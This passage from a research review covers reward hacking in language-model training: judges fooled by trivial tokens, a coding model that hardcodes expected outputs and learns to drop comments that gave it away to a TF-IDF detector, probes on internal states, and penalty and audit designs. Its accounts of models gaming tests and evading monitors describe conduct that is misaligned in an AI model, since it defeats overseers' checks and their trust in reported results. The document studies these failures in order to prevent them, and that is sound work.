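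Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it began with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. This agrees with the earlier calculation of the best policy, in which a text's final probability depends on both its starting probability and its reward. Exposure predicts later changes less well. Later in several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often overtook the first one.

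Lyu and colleagues had to make the patterns more common by briefly fine-tuning the model on data with the patterns planted in it. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any pattern, and control runs with the same fine-tuning but no planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward, so a successful cheat scores higher than most answers in its group.

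A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether models would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another was 93.3% accurate but accepted "{" on only 13% of problems, and models exploited it in one of three runs.

A better judge also can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges reduced exploitation without ending it, and that judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric but the original when they didn't. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the trained model was preferred on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, and the original on 78.4% without it. Criteria that rewarded including particular content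 carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. The trained model's answers became more complete (+1.07 points) but much less concise (−2.91) and less accurate (−0.85). Constraints that forbid things can make answers too short, but this rubric had the opposite effect.

Judges that reason before giving a score may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with ordinary judges got rising scores from those judges but falling scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge. Giving the ordinary judges rubrics did not solve this. Models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold-standard judge. However, two judges can share a weakness, so their agreement does not prove quality.

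A search over prompts can exploit a judge even when the model doesn't change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer added a stock introduction full of terms the judge scored highly, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the small sample used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

### Less copying and more invention

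In summarization, a model can also avoid the source's wording by making things up. "Motorists have already welcomed the plan" shares no three-word sequence with the earlier sentence about rush-hour charges, so it passes a trigram check, but nothing in the source supports it.

Researchers noticed the trade-off between avoiding copying and staying accurate before today's language models. *FEQA* (2020) found that summaries had more factual errors when they overlapped less with their sources. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues asked whether newer methods made summaries more faithful simply by copying more from the source. At the same level of copying, those methods did not consistently beat the control.

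The trade-off between faithfulness and new wording is not fixed, however. Ladhak and colleagues trained a selector to choose the most faithful and least copied summary of each document, and its choices beat the baseline in both respects on two datasets. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) raised faithfulness by 29.89% with only a 7.27% loss in a measure of new wording.

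*BLooP* (2026) encourages a model to use word pairs from the source as it writes a summary. This made summaries more faithful in both human and automatic evaluations, with no loss of readability. But Llama's summaries of news articles included fewer of the two-word phrases that appear in human-written references but not in the articles, with recall falling from 3.5% to 1.5%.

None of these studies trained a model with a penalty on copying, and *BLooP* encourages copying. Still, they suggest that such a penalty could make a model invent more unless the reward also checks claims against the source. The earlier results from Fang and colleagues are consistent with this, since their copying penalty lowered scores on questions about long documents until they also rewarded overlap with the relevant passages.

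## What happens when the check becomes the training penalty

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang and colleagues measured how well several detectors recognized cheating programs in a fixed collection, then used the same detectors as penalties while a model trained. Two detectors that examined only the program text did almost equally well on the fixed collection. When used as penalties, one kept cheating close to 1%, but the other ended up scoring honest programs higher than most of the cheating ones.

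### A model prompted to take shortcuts

The model, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve a competitive programming problem. It wrote a program, and a test file ran it on a few example inputs. If an example failed, the model saw the input, the expected output and the program's output, and tried again. In the version used for training, the model could not edit the test file. The reward was 1 if the final program passed these visible tests and 0 if not. Twelve hidden tests per problem helped show whether a program worked in general, but did not affect the reward.

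A program can pass the visible tests without solving the problem. If the task is to add two numbers and the only visible example expects 42, a program that always prints 42 will pass. Qwen3-8B rarely cheats like this on its own, so the researchers told it to pass the tests by any means and said that printing the expected outputs counted as success. It then cheated in 22% of attempts, compared with 0.9% under a neutral prompt. GPT-5.4 labelled the programs as honest or cheating, and a human auditor agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305.

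The model trained on 200 problems and attempted another 60 held-out problems every 20 steps. Without a penalty, about 85% of the programs that passed on held-out problems were cheats, and only 8% of all attempts passed without cheating.

### How the checks work

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives each word in a text a weight, much as BM25 does. In a common form, the weight is

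w = (1 + log f) · log(N/n)

where f is how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 programs, a single "print" gets a weight of 0.11 if 900 programs contain it, and a single "hardcoded" gets 3.0 if 50 do. The detector computes such weights for words and pairs of neighbouring words. A logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

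Another detector uses a syntax tree, which represents a program's structure, such as a loop containing a condition and a block of statements. Fifteen features compare the trees of the original and final test files and count changes such as deleted test cases. These features work very well when the model can edit the tests (AUC 0.988). When it can't, they never vary, and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

Seven further features describe the solution itself. They include the share of visible expected outputs that appear in the program as literals (values written directly into the code) and whether the program reads its input at all. Alone, these seven features score 0.978 on read-only tests but only 0.614 on editable ones. A logistic regression on all 22 features scores 0.973 on read-only tests and 0.991 on editable ones.

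The remaining checks use the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for every token. A simple classifier, often called a probe, multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up. The researchers' main probe scores every token from the states at two of the model's 36 layers and averages the eight highest scores. An alternative, the self-report probe, appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the finished program, then classifies the state at the last token.

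### Fixed-text and training results

Each penalty in the next table had a weight λ of 10. The fixed-text column gives the AUC for read-only tests, calculated within each problem so that a detector can't score higher by recognizing problems where cheating is more likely. The other AUCs are for passing programs that the model wrote during training. On held-out problems, the cheating rate is a share of passing programs, while honest passes are a share of all attempts.

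| Check | Fixed-text AUC | AUC, steps 61–120 | AUC, steps 121–240 | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 140–240 | Honest passes, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.967 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 14.6% |
| All 22 features | 0.973 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| Literal features only | 0.978 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 32.4% |
| Internal states | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
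| Self-report probe | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 29.3% |

The fixed-text scores did not show that TF-IDF would fail during training. It trailed the 22 features by only 0.006, and by 0.004 among programs that passed the visible tests. During training, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. By then honest programs usually scored higher than cheating ones, so the penalty favoured cheating.

On the training problems, cheats made up 46% of passing programs over steps 121 to 240 under the TF-IDF penalty, compared with 1.5% under the internal-state penalty. The held-out figure of 19.8% is an average of seven runs, and its 95% interval is wide (0.5% to 47.6%) because a few runs produced most of the cheating. The TF-IDF penalty can therefore fail badly, but the experiment does not show how often. A developer who stopped at step 120 would have seen only 4.7% cheating, although the AUC had already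 dropped to 0.68.

The check using only the seven literal features let more cheating through early on, but its AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, so the model had not learned to disguise its shortcuts. The other 15 features never change on read-only tests, so there this check and the 22-feature check differ only in how they weight the same seven features. The 95% interval for the 10.5% is 2.3% to 24.7%, which overlaps the interval for the 22-feature check, so the difference may be partly chance.

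### Why the TF-IDF penalty failed

In the original collection, 93% of the cheating programs on read-only tests had a comment stating that they were using a shortcut. Comments have no effect on what a program does, but TF-IDF counts their words along with the rest. The model largely stopped writing them, and 339 of the 344 cheating programs from steps 121 to 240 then scored below 0.5.

Suppose an honest program and a cheating one both have z = −2 without comments, and the word "hardcoded" in a comment adds 4.5. The cheat then scores 0.92 with the comment and 0.12 without it. With λ = 10, deleting the comment raises the cheat's reward from −8.2 to −0.2. An honest program that fails the tests and also scores 0.12 gets −1.2, which is more than the cheat gets with the comment but less than it gets without it.

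Even before the penalty, about 7% of the model's cheating programs lacked such a comment. By the earlier probability argument, penalizing the others will probably lead the model to write more programs like these.

Deleting comments doesn't remove the stored outputs. When Jiang and colleagues scored the same 344 cheats with detectors not used in those runs, the literal features had an AUC of 0.96 and all 22 features had 0.91. The internal-state detector flagged 96% of the cheats. The literal features lasted longer as a penalty probably because a program that prints a stored answer has to contain the answer in some form. The program could still disguise the answer, for example by writing 42 as 6 × 7, but the runs with this penalty showed no sign of successful disguise within 240 steps.

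*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen et al., 2025) found that penalizing specific strings in a model's written reasoning removed the strings but not the underlying behaviour.

### How large the penalty must be

Detecting a cheat is not enough if the penalty is too small. Let c be the check's score for a cheat that passes the visible tests, and f its score for an honest program that fails them. The cheat's reward is 1 − λc and the honest failure's is −λf. The cheat gets less when

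λ · (c − f) > 1

If the check gives honest failures a score near zero, this simplifies to λc > 1. No score is high enough when λ is 1 or less. With λ = 0.5, for example, even a cheat with c = 1 still gets a reward of 0.5. With λ = 2, any score above 0.5 is enough, and with λ = 10, any score above 0.1 is enough.

The next table compares this condition with the cheating that remained over steps 20 to 120. It uses earlier versions of the two internal-state checks, because the researchers tested those at all four weights.

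| λ | Cheat score needed | Cheating: internal states | Cheating: self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 81.3% | 52.5% |
| 1 | impossible | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| 2 | above 0.5 | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| 10 | above 0.1 | 2.7% | 4.4% |

Without a penalty, the cheating rate was 82% to 85%, so the internal-state penalty had almost no effect at λ = 0.5. The comparison between rows is not perfectly controlled because, except at λ = 2, training also included problems with a deliberately wrong visible test, which the model could pass only by cheating.

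Some settings came close to the limit. At λ = 1, the internal-state check gave cheats an average score of 0.89 and failures 0.05, for rewards of 0.11 and −0.05. The self-report probe gave cheats 0.67 and failures 0.13, for rewards of 0.33 and −0.13. If the scores stayed the same at λ = 2, a cheat's reward would be far below a failure's with the internal-state check (−0.78 against −0.10) but only slightly below it with the self-report probe (−0.34 against −0.26). This fits the higher cheating rate under the self-report penalty, though with eight pairs of runs, the difference in cheating rates could be chance.

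The condition does not fully predict what training will do, because training compares a cheat's reward with a group average that includes any honest passes. For example, a group of eight programs at λ = 1 might contain one honest pass, three cheats and four failures. Under the internal-state check, the honest pass gets 0.99 and the group average is 0.14. Each cheat gets 0.11, which is below average, so training makes cheating less likely. Under the self-report probe, each cheat gets 0.33, which is above the average of about 0.18. If the group had no honest pass, cheats would be above average under both checks.

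This may help explain what happened when training continued at λ = 1. By steps 260 to 360, cheating had fallen to zero under the internal-state penalty but was 51% under the self-report penalty. At λ = 0.5, however, cheating over steps 140 to 240 was 95% under the internal-state penalty and 41% under the self-report penalty, even though the internal-state penalty deducted more reward for each cheat. Jiang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

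The same calculation applies to other textual penalties. If copying a source earns 0.3 more task reward than an honest but weaker answer, the honest answer gets the higher total reward only when λ times the difference between the two answers' check scores exceeds 0.3.

### When honest answers pay the penalty

Raising λ also increases the penalty for false alarms. An honest program that passes and has a score of h gets a reward of 1 − λh, which is negative if λh is greater than 1. An empty answer with a score near zero then gets a higher reward. If failures score near zero, λ therefore has to be above 1/c but below 1/h.

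One version of the self-report probe exceeded the upper limit. With λ = 10, its average penalty on honest passing programs in steps 61 to 120 was 1.99, about twice the reward for passing. The internal-state penalty on such programs averaged 0.05. The next table shows the results of ten pairs of runs on the held-out problems.

| Step | Honest passes: internal states | Honest passes: self-report | Empty answers: internal states | Empty answers: self-report |
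|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24.3% | 18.5% | 26% | 41% |
| 240 | 26.7% | 7.2% | 17% | 74% |
| 360 | 21.8% | 2.2% | 21% | 90% |

At step 360, neither group of runs contained a passing cheat, but under one of the two penalties the model had mostly stopped writing programs. Judged by the cheating rate alone, both penalties would seem to have worked perfectly.

The training labels seem to have contributed to this. The first round of labelling counted many failed cheating attempts as honest, including cases where the model emptied the test file and wrote no solution, so the probe learned to give such cases low scores. After the researchers corrected the labels and refitted the probe, honest passes stayed at 26% over steps 260 to 360. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because the internal-state check used in these runs was also trained on the faulty labels but didn't cause the same collapse.

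A smaller weight helped too. With λ = 2, the faulty probe's average penalty on honest passing programs was about 0.6, and honest passes over steps 260 to 360 were 16.8%. Penalizing only the part of the score above 0.5, using λ · max(0, score − 0.5), kept honest passes at 17.1%, compared with 6.2% for the same probe without the cut-off. However, cheating was also higher, at 5.2% compared with 0.6%.

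### The range of the evidence

All the penalty runs used models from the Qwen family. In a repetition with Qwen3-14B, the internal-state penalty reduced cheating from 96% to 4%, but the repetition lasted only 120 steps. No run went beyond 360 steps, and the runs with the 22 features stopped at 240. Evasion of the TF-IDF check became severe only after step 120, so the checks that held might also fail in longer training.

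The results may not transfer to other tasks even without optimization pressure. On a different set of programming problems, the main internal-state detector's AUC was only 0.634, while an alternative version that had done slightly worse on the original problems scored 0.917.

Prose may also be harder to check than code. A cheating program had to contain the expected outputs, and the detector had access to them. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word of its source except some names and numbers. In that respect, the TF-IDF result may be the better guide to penalties on wording, since a model can often change words without losing any reward.

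### Normalizing programs before comparing them

Teachers who check programming homework for copying also need features that a cheat can't easily change. Devore-McDonald and Berger showed in *Mossad* (2020) that automated search can defeat widely used fingerprint-based tools. More recent defences rewrite programs into a standard form before comparing them.

Many of these defences build on JPlag, an open-source detector. It converts each program into tokens such as "loop start" and "assign", leaving out comments, names and values, so renaming a variable has no effect. It then finds runs of tokens that two programs share, discards the short runs, and reports how much of the programs the remaining runs cover. The conversion to tokens also removes the literals that exposed Qwen's cheating, because JPlag compares structure rather than values.

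Structural changes can still break up the matches. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two short programs that print the same square roots, each increased by one. One uses a "for" loop and the other a "while" loop, and one adds the 1 on a separate line. If a match must be at least three tokens long, their similarity is 0%.

Their system, Nocte, represents each program as a graph that combines its syntax tree with the order of execution and the dependencies between statements. It then normalizes the graph:

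1. Fourteen rules replace equivalent structures with a single version. For example, every "for" loop becomes a "while" loop, and a variable that the program uses only once gives way to its value.
2. Nocte removes statements that cannot affect the result.
3. It sorts the remaining statements into a fixed order that respects their dependencies.
4. It converts the graph back into tokens for JPlag to compare.

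The two example programs become identical. In tests on student homework that another program had restructured, the median similarity was 76 to 92 percentage points higher between copies and their sources than between unrelated programs. These tests favoured Nocte because the disguises used only the kinds of change that its rules cover.

Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, tested two other defences in more than four million comparisons. The first removes code that has no effect and standardizes the order of statements, as Nocte does. On copied Java programs padded with such code, it raised median similarity to the source from 5–20% to 97–100%, and barely changed the scores of unrelated programs. It did not help against restructuring. The second joins neighbouring matches across small gaps, which helps against more kinds of disguise but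 by a smaller amount.

Rewriting by a language model was harder to undo. When GPT-4 disguised the programs, the two defences together increased the gap between copies and unrelated programs by at most 19 points, and on one set of C++ homework the gap shrank slightly. Nocte made almost no practical difference. Some of GPT-4's versions used a different algorithm, which Nocte's rules don't try to reverse. GPT-4 also received no feedback from the detector, so a policy trained against such a check could well evade it better. After this kind of rewriting, a low similarity score does not show that a program was written independently (*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*).

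False alarms limit how far normalization can go. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) cites an analysis of exercises with solutions of about ten lines, in which the fingerprint tool Moss flagged 93% of submissions as similar without any evidence of cheating. There are only so many good ways to write a ten-line program, so a penalty on similarity would push a model towards needlessly strange code. Normalization can add to the problem, since Nocte slightly raised the similarity of unrelated programs in two of its four datasets.

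Sağlam and Schmid also ran an automated search against the defended detector, which comes closer to training against a penalty. The search kept changing each of 20 small C++ programs until the program was only 25% similar to the original. The median program roughly doubled in size without the defences and more than quadrupled with both. On one set of homework, both defences together raised the median search time from 48 to 190 minutes.

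The researchers conclude that this much effort would deter students and that teachers would notice the bloated programs. Neither obstacle protects a training penalty, because a training run already makes thousands of attempts and extra code doesn't lower the reward unless the reward function also penalizes length.

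## Updating penalties, holding checks back and auditing

If a check has gaps and never changes, a model can learn to exploit the same gaps throughout training. A developer who can't close every gap can still add penalties as new habits appear, measure the model with a check that never affects the reward, and have people read samples of the output.

### Writing new penalties during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a system that writes penalties while the policy trains. The main reward comes from a preference model, a network trained on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If the model gives two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). Such a model can give high scores to superficial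 habits, which training then makes more common.

Dynalize works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 answers from the previous batch, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores and the current penalties.
2. It looks for bad habits in answers that scored above their group's average. Training already makes the other answers less likely.
3. If a habit appears under at least two prompts, the model can describe it as a new penalty. A second pass rejects duplicates, and each round adds at most one penalty.
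4. A smaller model acts as judge and checks every answer against all the active penalties in a single pass.
5. A penalty retires when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

The reward is the preference model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty the answer triggers. By the formula above, one penalty offsets a predicted preference of 62% to 38%, and four penalties offset a predicted preference of 88% to 12%. Training continues while new penalties are written.

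Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. They measured quality with outside benchmarks, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories.

| Training | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
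| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, preference model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the preference model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. With Dynalize, the preference score ended up lower and the benchmark score higher. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which might have favoured Dynalize. But when two other judges rated the same counselling conversations, the gaps were at least as large (0.46 and 0.64 points). The counselling comparison uses one run of each kind, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

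Few developers would think in advance to ban habits such as starting replies with "Okay". Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began this way grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew the same way at first, then stopped growing when a penalty covered the habit. This was probably the penalty on filler such as "Okay, so", which took effect at step 47. In the other task, almost every story written without penalties came to contain the word "galactic". Habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the preference model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the source of the story prompts, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

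Baldo and colleagues' list of penalties suggests that some penalized habits came back in new wording, though they did not measure this. In counselling, penalties on unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques were added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, and penalties on restating the patient's words at length were added at steps 30 and 117. In the story task, a penalty on excessive length was added at step 25 and another at step 45, whose description mentioned repeated epilogues. The duplicate check may also have missed some overlaps, in which case several penalties described the same habit. By the end, replies still triggered an average of nearly two of the 20 counselling penalties, compared with more than four without Dynalize.

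The researchers tried to correct the preference model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs that favoured good replies without the penalized habits, but a policy trained on the new model still exploited it. They describe the penalties from this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, although several again concern stacked questions, restatement and clinical explanations. One new penalty was for abrupt replies such as "Night." The added pairs may have taught the preference model to favour brevity too strongly.

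Dynalize can only penalize a habit after it appears in the samples. If 1% of replies have a habit, independently of the prompt, a sample of 32 replies has only about a 4% chance of containing it under two or more prompts. If 5% of replies have it, the chance is about 47%. A rare but serious evasion could therefore go unnoticed for many rounds.

An easier way to avoid a fixed target is to vary which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on lists of criteria and left out a random selection at each step. All answers to a prompt were scored on the same criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable. A stronger judge then graded the answers. With about half the criteria left out, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% on science questions late in training, compared with 50.4% when every criterion counted. On medical questions it averaged 30.1%,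 compared with 28.2%. This slowed the exploitation but did not stop it, as the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when every criterion counted.

Overlapping criteria should be left out together. If two criteria reward the same habit and each is independently left out 50% of the time, the habit still earns a reward 75% of the time.

### Deducting reward or discarding the answer

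When a check flags an answer, the developer can either lower its reward or leave it out of the training update. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two on programming problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per setting. A 4-billion-parameter model earned a reward of 0.5 for a program that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a program could pass without solving the problem by replacing that function. Without a check, the model learned to do this in all ten runs.

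The researchers tried checks of different accuracy. One used the true labels, and others used those labels with 10%, 30% or 50% flipped at random. They also tested two realistic checks, a language-model judge and a classifier that read the policy's internal states. The standard deduction was 3.

If the check is 90% accurate, a cheating attempt earns 0.5 when flagged and 3.5 when missed, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. If 35% of honest attempts succeed and the check wrongly flags 10% of all honest attempts, an honest attempt averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, which is higher than the average for cheating. With 70% accuracy, cheating averages 1.4 and honesty 0.65, and the deduction would have to exceed about 4.9 for honest attempts to score higher.

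Even so, the randomly wrong checks with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as realistic checks of similar or higher initial accuracy. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but the judge's errors followed a pattern. The judge missed slightly more cheats when an explanation followed the code, and 29% of cheats included such an explanation in runs with the judge, compared with 5% in runs without a check.

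Discarding flagged answers failed in four of ten runs even with the true labels. A program was labeled a cheat only if it replaced the tests and did not solve the problem, so programs that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward.

Suppose a group contains one cheat, one correct program that also replaces the tests, and two failures, with rewards of 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If the developer discards the cheat, the other three rewards average 1.5. The correct program is 2 points above that average, so training makes replacing the tests more likely. If the developer instead deducts 3 from the cheat's reward, the group average is 1.25 and the cheat is 0.75 below it. Training on the cheat then makes replacing the tests less likely, though training on the correct program still makes it more likely.

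Discarding worked better than deducting reward with the internal-state classifier. It kept the policy from learning to alter its internal states to avoid detection, although some runs still learned to cheat in ways the classifier had missed from the start. Discarding had no advantage with the judge. A textual check is more like the judge, because both use only the output, so the judge result favours deducting reward for textual checks.

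A deduction can also be too large. When Wong and colleagues made the deduction proportional to the classifier's score and doubled its maximum, 40% of runs ended up producing useless answers, such as a program that only printed a greeting.

Discarding cheating examples may be more useful before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing cheats from the examples a model first learned to imitate kept cheating near zero throughout later reinforcement learning. Deducting reward during reinforcement learning also reduced cheating and preserved task performance.

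Wong and colleagues also tested their recommendations on prose. They rewarded a model for writing short biographies but gave too much weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them. A penalty from the original judge did not help. A more capable judge with a lower threshold, together with easier prompts, reduced the rate of biographies with invented facts by 86.2 percentage points. A reference article then supported 32% of the claims, compared with 9% under the original judge and 49% when the reward did not overvalue detail.

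### Checks that stay out of the reward

A held-out check measures the policy during training but never affects the reward. When the check in the reward flags fewer answers, there may be fewer violations, or the violations may be better hidden. A held-out check can help distinguish the two. For example, Jiang and colleagues used a detector kept out of the reward to find the cheats that their word-based penalty no longer caught.

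Yang and colleagues graded their policy every 20 steps on a benchmark separate from the training questions. They used both the training judge and a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much and had no effect on training. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

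A gap between the two judges' scores proves little by itself, because one judge may be more lenient. A constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises, but this could still happen if the held-out judge's own errors change as the policy's style changes. A developer should therefore read some of the answers on which the judges disagree.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the gap more directly. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three held-out judges. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with a stronger one it stayed between 15% and 21%. The training judge's own score didn't show the problem, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

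A check can stop working even if it is kept out of the reward. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge used in training became 43% less accurate, and three other judges became 30% to 34% less accurate even though the policy had never trained against them. A held-out check should therefore work differently from the trained one where possible. A developer who repeatedly changes the training set-up to improve the held-out score also puts some optimization pressure on the held-out check, so a final audit should use evidence that wasn't used in those decisions.

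### Designing a summarizer that doesn't copy

Suppose a developer wants a model to summarize news articles without copying them. A summary has to report what the article says, so a ban on reusing content would defeat the purpose. The developer might instead count a summary as copying if it contains ten or more consecutive words from the article outside quotation marks, or if most of its sentences each reword a single article sentence. The model can still combine and condense information, and a person can judge compliance by reading the two texts side by side.

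A wording check normalizes the summary and the article, then looks for runs of words they share. A search check uses embeddings to find the article sentence most similar to each summary sentence, and flags the summary if more than half of these matches exceed a similarity threshold. The developer sets the threshold using good human summaries of the same articles.

The next table shows what happens if the developer penalizes summaries flagged by either check, or only those flagged by both. The error rates are invented, and the two checks' errors are assumed to be independent.

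| Rule | Verbatim copies found | Sentence-by-sentence paraphrases found | Good summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording check alone | 95% | 0% | 2% |
| Search check alone | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Either check | 99.5% | 80% | 11.8% |
| Both checks | 85.5% | 0% | 0.2% |

With the "either" rule, a good summary avoids a penalty only if both checks pass it, so if false alarms are independent, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. With the "both" rule, it is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%. If the false alarms overlapped as much as possible, the rates would be 10% and 2%. The "both" rule is more precise, but a policy can evade it by getting past the easier of the two checks. The developer should therefore choose "either" and accept more false alarms.

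The deduction has to be large enough that close paraphrases score lower on average than good summaries, but small enough that a wrongly flagged good summary still scores higher than an empty one. Suppose a grader that checks coverage and accuracy gives a close paraphrase 1.0, a good summary 0.8 and an empty one 0.1, and the copying checks flag 80% of paraphrases and 11.8% of good summaries. With a deduction of λ, paraphrases average 1.0 − 0.8λ and good summaries average 0.8 − 0.118λ, so the first condition requires λ to be above about 0.29. The second requires it to be below 0.7. A deduction of 0.5 meets both conditions, but a paraphrase that the checks miss still earns 1.0, the highest score, whatever λ is.

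To find such paraphrases, the developer can have a held-out judge compare summaries of articles not used in training with the articles themselves every 20 steps. Suppose the checks used in training flag 30% of summaries at first and the judge flags 28%. If the checks later flag only 4% while the judge flags 25%, the policy has probably learned to paraphrase in a way the checks miss. A language model can then read summaries that passed the checks and describe the new pattern so that the developer can add a penalty for it, as in Dynalize. The developer can also test for known kinds of copying with trap articles full of quotable passages.

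After training ends, people should read a random sample of summaries next to their articles. If a share p of all summaries breaks the rule, the chance of finding no violation in n independent samples is

(1 − p)^n

If the true violation rate were 1%, an audit of 300 summaries would find no violations about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300), and less often if the rate were higher. Finding zero violations in 300 summaries therefore puts an upper limit of about 1% on the rate, at 95% confidence. For an audit of n summaries with no violations, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 summaries. A single violation in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

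This calculation assumes that the readers notice every violation. The developer can test the readers by mixing in known paraphrases. If they find only 80% of these, the upper limit on the violation rate after a clean audit of 300 summaries rises to about 1.25%. The sample also has to resemble the articles the model will summarize in use, and the result no longer applies if training continues. Summaries on which the two kinds of check disagree are worth reading too, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

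No experiment has tested this design as a whole. The table shows what each choice rests on.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Compare sentences, not whole texts | Experiments on fixed texts by Guo, Xie and colleagues, who searched for sources |
| Penalize if either check flags the summary | Reasoning, with invented error rates |
| Deduct reward instead of discarding | Training experiments by Wong and colleagues, on programs |
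| Deduct 0.5 | Reasoning from assumed scores, although experiments show that deductions can be too small or too large |
| Add penalties during training | Training experiments by Baldo and colleagues, on counselling and stories |
| Hold back a different kind of check | Training experiments on programs and rubrics, none on copying |
| Audit 300 random summaries | A probability calculation |
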